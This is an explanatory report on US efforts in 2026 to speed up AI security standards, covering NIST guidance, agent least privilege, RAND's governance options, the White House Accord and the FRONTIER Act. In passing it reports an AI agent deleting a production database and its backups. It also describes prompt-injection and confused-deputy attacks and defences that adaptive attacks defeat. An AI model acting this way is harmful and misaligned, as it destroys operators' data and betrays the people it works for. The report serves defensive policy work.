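# Speeding up AI security standards in the United States: the proposals, the evidence and the cost in assurance

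## What AI security standards are and how they reach practice

AI security standards are agreed descriptions of how to protect AI systems from attack, theft and misuse. They cover the data a model learns from, its weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief can copy and run) and the tools through which a system acts. AI risk management is the broader process by which an organisation finds, measures, reduces and monitors the harms an AI system may cause. Many of those harms involve no attacker. For example, a hiring tool can treat applicants unfairly while working as designed. People easily confuse the two because risk management documents often include security as one part.

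Most of these standards are voluntary in the United States. Organizations have to follow them only when a legislature, an agency or a customer requires it, which may happen years after publication or never. Since 29 September 2026, under the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), federal agencies have written "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence".

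### Laws, standards, guidelines and frameworks

A law binds the people it covers, but it can also call for guidance that is optional. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, for example, set a legal definition of AI and directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce, to develop a voluntary risk framework for companies.

Specialists use the word "standard" more narrowly than the press does. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* quotes the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI, fits that definition. It is also a voluntary consensus standard, meaning one that interested parties agree on in an open process, usually in a private body,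 and that nobody has to follow unless a law or contract requires it.

A guideline is advice that its authors can issue without any such agreement. For example, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. A framework, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, is looser still. It gives an organisation a structure for its decisions and leaves the choice of safeguards mostly to that organisation.

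### What the main documents ask for

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, sorts an organisation's work into four functions: govern (assign responsibility and set policy), map (work out where a system will run and whom it could harm), measure those risks, and manage them in order of priority. Nobody certifies organisations for using the framework, though the drafters of other standards have referred to it explicitly.

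ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023, is more demanding. An organisation must adopt an AI policy, name the people responsible, assess the risks and impacts of its systems, choose controls from an annex or justify leaving them out, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certifier can then audit these arrangements and issue a certificate. The certifier judges how the organisation runs its AI work, so a certified company may still ship a model that a determined attacker can fool.

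NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than a thousand controls for information systems in general. A control is a specific safeguard, such as a limit on which files a program can open. A federal agency starts from a baseline, a much shorter set that every covered organisation should have in place, then adds or drops controls to suit the system.

NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI by writing overlays, each a selection of controls tailored to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned use cases: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the security of AI developers themselves. NIST had aimed to release the first overlay for public comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The project page, last updated on 20 October 2026, listed a concept paper from August 2025 and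 an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026, but no public draft of any overlay. Organisations may adopt as much or as little of the overlays as they like.

NIST has also begun to connect these documents. A preliminary draft from December 2025, described in Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, applies the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, defending networks with AI, and resisting attackers who use AI. The drafters gave each outcome a proposed priority from one to three, which helps security teams decide what to do first.

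### The attacks that controls address

People need common names for attacks before they can agree on defences. The NIST draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) offers a taxonomy that sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of a system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST released it as SP 2400-102 on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December.

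Its listed subjects include four kinds of attack. In evasion, an attacker crafts an input that makes a trained model err, such as a slightly altered image that a classifier misreads. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data and may plant a flaw that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears. In a privacy breach, the attacker extracts information that should have stayed private, such as personal records from the training data. In abuse, someone uses a working system for harmful purposes that its maker did not intend.

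The new draft concentrates on agents, AI systems that can take actions through tools with little supervision, and NIST (2026) announced a separate index of attacks on them. The March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), already covered prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into the text a model reads. In the indirect form, the instructions are in a web page or email that the agent opens while doing its job. When presenting that edition, Vassilev said one purpose of its index was to let others cite a single attack or mitigation precisely, and so help industry build products that check compliance.

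A separate NIST draft, SP 800-239 on AI data centres, covers physical and network protection of the machines. It treats security there as a responsibility shared by the operator, the tenants and the model's owner.

### Who does what

NIST writes guidance, does the measurement research behind it and contributes text and expertise to standards bodies. It also coordinates the federal government's part in AI standards work. It cannot order a private company to do anything. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests advanced models, some of them before release, under voluntary agreements with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI.

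The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends federal civilian networks. It can issue binding directives to civilian agencies, but it only advises everyone else. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reported one example of its advice, an alert of 30 November 2026 that recommended tighter limits on access, among other measures. The National Security Agency (NSA) protects military and intelligence systems and has its own centre for AI security, which helped write the October incident practices.

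Private bodies write most formal standards. The most active on AI is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC, which has dozens of AI standards besides 42001. Others have a narrower focus, such as the OpenID Foundation, which works on login and digital identity. Government agencies take part as one group of stakeholders among many.

Checking compliance with a standard is separate work from writing it. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a report on lessons for AI from older standards, uses the ISO and IEC term "conformity assessment" for any demonstration that a product or organisation meets stated requirements, whether through testing, inspection, auditing, certification or accreditation. Accreditation bodies examine certifiers, who in turn examine companies. The report recommends that the White House budget office commission a study of who should handle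 accreditation for AI, so that certifiers judge consistently.

Federal law favors standards from private bodies. Under the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, agencies must use voluntary consensus standards instead of their own unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. The Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-119 sets out how agencies should apply the rule and defines a consensus process as one with openness, a balance of interests, due process and a way to appeal. SP 800-53 has a different legal basis, because Congress gave NIST the job of writing security rules for federal information systems under another statute. Agencies therefore get their AI security requirements from both private bodies and NIST, and the private bodies' standards have to wait for outside agreement.

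### One safeguard from research to enforcement

Least privilege is the rule that a user or program should have only the access its task requires. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975, and research on AI agents started from it. The open question was how to apply it to software that decides as it goes which tools to use. An administrator can list in advance what a payroll program needs, but Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* explains that this is harder for an agent because its behaviour may shift as it gathers information. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, an agent at the software company PocketOS ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task in May 2026 and deleted a production database and its backups. The chief executive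 blamed blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone.

NIST opened its own inquiry in January 2026 with a public request for information on agent security. Replies were due on 9 March (Collins, 2026, *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI*), so NIST had to wait two months for a full set.

In February 2026, NIST published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper made up largely of questions, including how an enterprise should identify an agent and which existing standards need adapting. It received more than 600 responses. Eight months later, on 27 October, the blog post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles that drew on those responses. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*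 summarises them: each agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it; its access is minimal, temporary and revocable; a human steps in when the stakes rise; and the agent cannot alter the record of its actions. A detailed practice guide is still to come.

Respondents to the January request quickly agreed on the broad direction. Technology Policy Institute (2026) reviewed the replies and found that a large group, including the identity company Okta and the network company Cloudflare, wanted agents to have their own verifiable credentials, narrow permissions and revocation at machine speed. Several others, including the security firm CrowdStrike, wanted at least one fixed rule outside the model to decide what an agent may do. Their reason was that a model's own refusal should not count as a control, since one filing cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past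 them more than 90% of the time.

Turning that into a consensus standard is slower, because the parties have to settle technical details and the products have to exist. The OpenID Foundation (2026) warned in its filing that agent systems need finer-grained access decisions than current identity infrastructure, which is still maturing, can supply. NIST also concedes that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. For some other AI topics, it is piloting a shortcut called zero drafts, in which its staff write a text with public comment and hand the advanced draft to a standards body.

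Agencies can publish advice without waiting for any of this. Practice 1.1 in the October guideline from NIST, NSA and CISA is to limit an agent's access to sensitive information, systems and tools to what its intended tasks need. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the document to a NIST workshop in May, five months before publication. The guideline is less detailed as a result of this speed, and an administrator who reads practice 1.1 learns the goal but little about which credentials to issue or how long they should last.

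Implementation then falls to each organisation. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion piece, gives an example. A purchasing specialist may be able to open several document stores, but an agent that summarises files from one of them needs only read access to that one. Someone has to decide what access each agent needs for each task. NIST notes that the essential tools, such as short-lived and narrowly scoped credentials, already exist, yet many systems still grant broad rights by job role. A firm whose agents borrow employees' accounts must first separate the agents' access from those accounts, which may well take longer than buying the new software.

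A checker compares each agent's permissions with its task and then tries to push the agent beyond them. The second step matters because an outsider can trick a trusted program into using its legitimate rights on the outsider's behalf, which is known as a "confused deputy" attack. NIST considers least privilege effective against this attack only in combination with other measures, such as clear delegation and access decisions made outside the model. An auditor who looked only at permissions could therefore pass a system that remains open to the attack. Until the overlays or the practice guide appear, auditors also lack a shared federal text defining sufficient least privilege for an agent.

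Some security controls relevant to AI agents are already enforceable. SP 800-53 has long included a least-privilege control, and Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, an article by lawyers, notes that contractors must implement the catalogue under federal acquisition rules and under FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use. Officials lack a version written for agents. David Soto, security chief at the firm Trellix, told IT Brew that government efforts were "barely starting" and that officials should amend existing policies to spell out what they mean when an agent does the work. Even a finished overlay would bind a contractor only once an agency or a contract required it. Lawmakers can also encourage adoption with a safe harbour, which gives legal protection to an organisation that follows a named standard.

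### Stages of adoption and depth of assurance

Claims about how widely firms use a standard are of little use unless they specify whether firms have endorsed, implemented or verified it. An organisation has endorsed a standard when it claims to follow it, implemented it when the controls are in place, and verified it when someone has checked them. A company could quickly endorse least privilege for agents by publishing a policy, while its agents kept using an administrator's password.

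Verification varies in assurance depth, which is the amount of evidence behind a claim that controls work. This depth increases roughly in steps. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates for a mid-sized organisation.

| Rung | What it can detect | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation: the organisation signs a statement that it complies | Gaps that staff notice, and admit, while preparing the statement | Days to weeks |
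| Independent audit: an outsider checks against stated criteria | Missing policies, and records or permissions in the sample that contradict the claim | One to several months; up to a year or more if the audit covers a long period |
| Independent test: outsiders attack the system | Controls that exist on paper and fail under pressure | Weeks |
| Continuous monitoring: repeated or automated checks while the system runs | New permissions, drift and odd behaviour after the audit date | Months to set up, then minutes to days per finding |
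| Repeated independent testing with full access, including to model weights, logs and staff | Flaws that insiders missed or hid, and fixes that broke after an update | Weeks per round, after months of arranging access |

A careless self-attestation would miss the agent with the administrator's password, while an auditor would find it if that agent fell in the sample. Without ever seeing the password, a tester might discover that the agent can delete a database. A monitoring system could raise an alarm on the day someone granted the extra rights. However, the organisation usually controls its own monitoring, so the checks are more frequent but not more independent. Monitors can also fail, so NIST, NSA and CISA list testing and securing them as a separate practice.

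The higher levels of assurance matter more for AI than for most products because AI products keep changing. ISO management-system certificates normally run for three years with lighter yearly visits, and a company may replace its model several times in that period. Narayanan and colleagues urged federal agencies to set up processes for re-testing systems as they change. In June 2026 NIST (2026) offered a mathematical proof, which extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, in support of moving AI security to continuous monitoring and updating. However, the methods for checking AI systems are less mature than the lists of things to check. When NIST and outside stakeholders ranked AI topics by readiness for standardisation, they put terminology, testing methods and security in the urgent and ready group, and conformity assessment in the group that needs more scientific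 work first.

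## The proposals for faster adoption and the powers they rely on

A voluntary standard spreads faster when somebody with power over companies promotes it, and the current American proposals differ mainly over who should do so. Congress can require compliance by law, agencies can refuse to buy from companies that don't comply, an industry body can expel members, and officials with none of those powers can ask companies to comply. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), written for the nonprofit research organisation RAND, groups the possible approaches into four options, drawing on a study of seven older compliance regimes and interviews with people in government, security and the AI industry. The measures of 2026 fit these options well enough to use them as a guide, though some fall under two.

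### RAND's four options

The ratings in the last column are the researchers' judgements, not measurements.

| Option | Who leads, and with what power | Requirements | Checking | Penalties | Security; compliance; burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory federal standards | A new institute in the Department of Commerce, under an act of Congress | Baseline controls, plus outcomes that the riskiest developers must achieve | Inspections, break-in tests by government teams, incident reports, whistleblowers | Fines, suspension of operations, public naming | High; high; heavy |
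| Authorisation for federal use | The General Services Administration, through purchasing rules | Three tiers that follow the sensitivity of the government's data | Accredited outside assessors, vulnerability scans, incident reports | Loss of authorisation | Medium; medium; medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of developers, by its members' consent | Controls that the members write | Outside auditors, incident reports, a public register | Loss of the certificate, public naming | Medium-low; medium-low; light |
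| Voluntary collaboration | Agencies and firms together, with market forces as the only pressure | None in common | None in common | None | Low; low; light |

Under the mandatory option, a developer's duties would grow with the computing power it uses to train a model. Above 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), the developer would need a security plan strong enough to stop a hostile state, and government testers would try to break in. Between 10²³ and 10²⁶, it would meet the baseline and undergo a yearly audit, and below that it would register its models and certify itself. A developer that failed an inspection would first get a repair plan with deadlines, such as 30 days for a critical failure, and would pay fines only if it missed them. Mitch and colleagues suggest fines for the worst violations of $10 million at first and perhaps $5 million for each further day, capped at, say,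 2% of annual revenue. A company with $5 billion in revenue would reach that cap after 18 further days. After that, the regulator's main leverage would be its power to halt training or deployment.

The purchasing option needs no new statute. The White House budget office would issue a memo, procurement officials would write a contract clause, and FedRAMP, the existing approval programme for cloud services, would open an AI branch. A developer would hire an accredited assessor, submit a security plan and receive an authorisation that might last two years, with a new assessment after any major model update. However, the rule would reach only firms that want federal business. A very strict rule might also persuade some of them to give up that business, so officials would have reason to avoid making it too strict.

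The argument for industry certification is that engineers at the labs know which controls work and what they cost, and that a firm that helped write a rule is less likely to treat it as paperwork. But the same firm also has a strong incentive to make the rule lenient. Mitch and colleagues accept both points, and add that even the industry-run regimes they studied, in electricity and card payments, depended on powers that government had authorised. No AI consortium has such powers. Their summary rates the burden on industry as light, while their detailed chapter calls it moderate, so small differences between their ratings are weak evidence.

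The RAND researchers did not rate the options for speed, though they remark that the purchasing option could start sooner because the acquisition rules already exist. Each of the three compliance regimes also needs some requirements that nobody has finished writing, and a statute can compel companies to follow a standard only once the standard exists. The mandatory and purchasing options rely on NIST standards for AI security "when developed". The industry version would borrow from SP 800-53 and add AI controls that its members had yet to agree on. NIST's unfinished overlays would help all three. As a stopgap, the researchers offer RAND's own five-level scale for protecting model weights.

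### Orders to agencies, invitations to developers

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives federal agencies instructions they must follow but leaves participation voluntary for AI developers. CISA had 30 days to issue binding directives and other guidance to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems. The Treasury had the same 30 days to form a clearinghouse with industry that would find software flaws and decide which patches should go out first.

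The order sets up a voluntary process for developers. Officials first build a classified benchmark of how well models can hack, and the director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then ask whether a model it is building meets that threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer may also choose those partners together with officials, so that operators of power grids or hospitals can start on their defences early. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or pre-clearance.

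An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days for review before release. The White House had invited executives to a signing ceremony in late May but called it off after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against the text, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump said he did not want a "blocker" on the American lead over China. That argument has some merit against long reviews before release, since developers bring out new models every few months and a 90-day wait could use up most of a lead. It is much weaker against security standards, because most of the controls that prevent theft of a model's weights can run alongside development without delaying release. Theft also threatens the American lead, since a rival that steals the weights saves the whole cost of training the model, and the order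 lists protection from theft by adversaries among its aims.

The order gave officials 60 days to design the framework, and they roughly met that deadline. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on 4 August to settle the rules for frontier models. Two months is very fast for a document of this kind, but the government did not publish it, and smaller labs objected. Their objection is hard to answer, because companies that were not at the meeting cannot adopt rules they have never seen, and no outsider can check whether the companies that attended are following them. Officials can reasonably keep the hacking benchmark secret, since developers could otherwise train models to score just under the threshold, but that reason does not apply to the rules on access,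 confidentiality and timing.

Lennett reports opposing criticisms of the order's voluntary approach. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the voluntarism a fiction and warned that open-ended orders give officials a way to intervene in other parts of AI development, including content. If Thierer is right, companies face more pressure than the order states, with no published limits and no route of appeal.

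### The White House Accord

On 29 September the President and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reproduces most of the wording. Under the accord, each company should run internal controls on its models during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats as well as models that break into systems unprompted. It should assign an internal team to check those controls and have an independent auditor or evaluator assess them. An independent committee of its board should receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed.

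Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the arrangement as voluntary, and lawyers who read the text agree. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former negotiator for the federal committee that vets foreign investment, gives the sharpest reading. That committee may accept a company's promises only if they are effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The Accord's wording on the layers is "we believe each company should implement" them, and nobody can prove that a company has breached a statement of belief. The word "will" appears only in the companies' promise to meet regularly and set standards and best practices. A closing line in which the companies declare themselves "committed to doing this" is a little firmer, but it sets no deadline and no test of whether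 they have complied.

A more hopeful analysis in the National Law Review noted that the text sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence, no testing method and no duty to publish what they find. It argued, however, that a duty to have working controls and let outsiders test them will probably stay useful longer than a rule on how to build a model. That is the best argument for letting industry fill in the details, but an audit needs criteria, and here the companies under audit will write them and will also choose and pay the auditor.

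In one day the six companies endorsed a set of practices that formal bodies might have debated for years. Outsiders can rely only on the companies' own statements about whether they have implemented the practices or had them verified. The signatories did say that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### Licensed verifiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already introduced a similar bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. It combines the legal force of RAND's mandatory option with private checkers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office explains the design, and the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the legal detail.

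The rules cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as RAND's top tier. Every developer of such a model must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when deploying it, and must tell the Department of Commerce about critical safety incidents, including the theft of weights. A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending during the previous three years, must also publish and follow a written framework for catastrophic risk that covers the cybersecurity of its weights, and hire an independent auditor each year to check that it does. A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by Commerce that can see the company's unredacted records at any time.

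The auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if they reduce risk so that a model's expected benefits exceed its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could disagree about the same model. Much would depend on the plan each verifier must submit to get a licence, which sets out its benchmarks, metrics and methods. Once Commerce had approved a few of these plans, they would probably become the working standards for the largest labs.

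Some licence terms push verifiers to keep their methods up to date. Commerce must revoke a licence if new technology has made the holder's methods obsolete. It must also revoke one if models the verifier passed turn out to fall short, unless the verifier had reported the fault and the developer ignored the advice. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who may suspend work on the model or its use. A provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary makes a new finding. Violating such an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and breaching the ordinary duties up to $1 million.

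Supporters argue that the design offers speed and expertise. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes that the bill draws on specialists who have more capacity than the government and compete for work, while Commerce sets the entry conditions and steps in only for emergencies. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praised it as the start of a competitive market. Hardly any such market exists yet, which is the design's weak point. The bill's drafters seem to have anticipated this, because Congress's auditors would have to report every year on the state of the market and on whether verifiers remain independent of the companies they assess. Competition could also lower standards if developers chose the most lenient verifier, and the licence conditions are the bill's main safeguard against that.

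Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to write the rules, and large developers would have a year to publish frameworks and hire their first auditors. Even if Congress passed the bill tomorrow, no audits would be compulsory before late 2027.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors respond to worries about small firms by leaving them out of the bill. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin says the bill covers only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models and spares startups the red tape. RAND's mandatory option is more intrusive because developers well below the frontier would have to register and meet a baseline. The worry about small firms has a basis, as Mitch and colleagues note that small defence contractors already find security rules a barrier to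 entry.

However, the bill's size tests leave gaps. A developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests to count as large. A lab that had raised and spent several billion dollars but sold almost nothing would escape the framework and the yearly audit, although its weights might be as valuable to a thief as any other developer's. Commerce could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This limit matters if better methods let developers train equally dangerous models with less computing power, which the bill anticipates by requiring Commerce to take gains in efficiency into account.

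### State laws and pre-emption

States have moved faster than Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar model and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

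California's clause names no particular standard, so a company could comply whether it cites ISO/IEC 42001 or its trade group's handbook. But the clause needs no amendment when a new standard comes out, so it can give future standards some legal weight. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause on "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", but it doesn't include the word "standards".

Pre-emption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the California and New York acts, and an Illinois bill, as the kind of law the clause targets, although the word "new" might seem to exempt existing laws. States would keep their general laws, their rules for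 companies that use AI, their protections for minors and their own purchasing rules.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wants a single federal rulebook for AI. At a debate on 1 December, its head, Matt Schruers, argued that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most and could push some services out of a state altogether (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports the association's estimate that pre-empting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, and notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The same analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025.

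This case is weaker for frontier security. Schruers's example of conflicting rules concerned age checks and the storage of personal data. Few of the 131 laws set rules for how developers protect their models, and those that do mostly exempt small companies. California's framework duty starts at $500 million in annual revenue. Frontier developers now face a few similar state laws, which are a minor burden, rather than different rules in every state.

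Opponents of pre-emption also make an argument about speed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered an earlier version of the House proposal in June. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it, including Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at the December debate. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by ArcaMax that the bill would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling.

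The strongest objection may be a narrower one about timing. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing and broadly supports the FRONTIER Act, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. If the Act overrode state laws as soon as it was enacted, California's requirement to publish a framework could lapse up to a year before the federal requirement began.

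The administration has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws and cut off certain broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such authority (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

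Persuasion has worked better than litigation so far. Fiefia's own bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a Utah House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "an unfixable bill". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that Fiefia later unseated a state senator and plans to bring the bill back.

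On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that leaves states more authority. Under what she calls floor pre-emption, state laws that protect people more than the federal act would survive, and the act would override weaker ones. This answers most of Carson's objection but denies industry much of what it hoped to gain. Readers of the outline are already asking who would decide which of two laws is more protective. A short reporting deadline with a narrow definition of an incident is hard to rank against a longer deadline with a broad one.

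### Congress in early December 2026

No federal statute on frontier AI security is close to passage. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. Trahan had promised the full text of her new version but had not released it by late November (Targeted News Service; Broadband Breakfast). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to build their successors with little human involvement.

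The current bill lapses when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will be able to pass a bill through the House and hold hearings in both chambers, but they will be short of the 60 votes that most Senate bills need and well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Trump has twice preferred voluntary terms this year, so a mandatory bill would need either his consent or many Republican votes. The law firm Crowell & Moring's forecast, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), finds bipartisan interest in mandatory risk frameworks for frontier developers but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

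The annual defence authorisation bill is the only vehicle for AI legislation likely to advance this month, and the AI dispute in it is over chip exports. Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reported that an amendment before the Senate would stop exports of certain top-end chips to China, while the House version had no similar provision. Lau and colleagues note that House leaders of both parties have since backed adding restrictions to the final bill. Export controls may slow a rival's training runs, but they do not require American developers to protect their model weights or limit what their agents can access.

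### When competitors write the rules together

The Accord's one firm promise carries its own legal risk. Six companies, several of them direct competitors, have promised to meet regularly and agree on how to run part of their business. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a private plaintiff who wins can collect triple damages. A standard can restrain trade even if it doesn't mention prices, for example by requiring a control that only the richest labs can afford, or by barring every lab from releasing a model until all of them have finished some test.

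The Supreme Court ruled on an abuse of this kind in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). People tied to a maker of boiler safety cut-offs sat on the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. They used their positions to obtain a letter suggesting that a competitor's device violated the code, and the competitor lost sales. The Court held the society itself liable, although it had gained nothing from the scheme. A consortium that publicly revokes AI developers' certificates, as in RAND's industry option, would have to guard against such abuse.

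Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company on 18 September 2026, eleven days before the Accord. They allege that the companies' leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

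Companies can agree on how to guard model weights or log what agents do and still compete on products. Courts treat an agreement on the pace of releases far more severely under antitrust law because it limits output. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Congress has already eased antitrust rules for standards bodies. Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, courts must judge a body's standard-setting by its overall effect on competition instead of treating it as automatically illegal. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission of its work pays only actual damages, not triple, if it loses a case. The act covers only organisations with the kind of open consensus process that Circular A-119 describes, and it does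 not protect the companies that take part in them.

The Accord provides for no such process, so its signatories can hardly rely on the 2004 act when they meet. The President's signature does not help them much either, because official encouragement alone gives no immunity from antitrust law. They could take their drafts to an open body such as SC 42, where rivals and outsiders can object and a claim of collusion is harder to sustain, but the process would be slower. A federal mandate would remove most of the problem, because a company that follows a rule written by Commerce has not made an agreement with its competitors.

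## Economic theory: why firms underinvest and why consensus is slow

Many companies would protect their AI systems less than the public needs, even if every standard were finished and antitrust law posed no risk. A company pays the whole cost of its security, but customers and strangers bear much of the damage when that security fails. Separately, companies that all want a standard may still hold out in committee for years over whose proposal to adopt. Economists have modeled both problems, and a few numerical examples show where a mandate, a purchasing rule or a government draft would make a difference.

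### What a firm spends on its own

Most economic work on security budgets starts from a model that the accounting professors Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains for managers that a firm should keep spending until the next dollar reduces its expected loss by only a dollar.

Suppose a breach would cost the firm L, and the chance of one is v if the firm spends nothing extra. One of Gordon and Loeb's formulas, in its simplest form, puts the chance after spending z at v/(az + 1), where a expresses how much protection a dollar buys. The firm wants the lowest total of expected loss and spending:

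vL/(az + 1) + z

One more dollar cuts the expected loss by vLa/(az + 1)². The firm stops when that saving has fallen to exactly 1, which happens when az + 1 equals the square root of vLa. The best amount to spend is therefore

z = (√(vLa) − 1)/a

Suppose a firm has a 50% chance of a breach (v = 0.5), $20 million to lose, and a = 1 per million dollars. Its expected loss is $10 million. The first million spent on security halves the chance of a breach, which cuts the expected loss by $5 million. The second million cuts it by $1.7 million and the third by only $0.8 million. Under the formula, the firm does best by spending about $2.2 million, which leaves a 16% chance of a breach.

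That is 22% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb showed that the best spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss for two broad families of formula, though other researchers have since found formulas for which it does.

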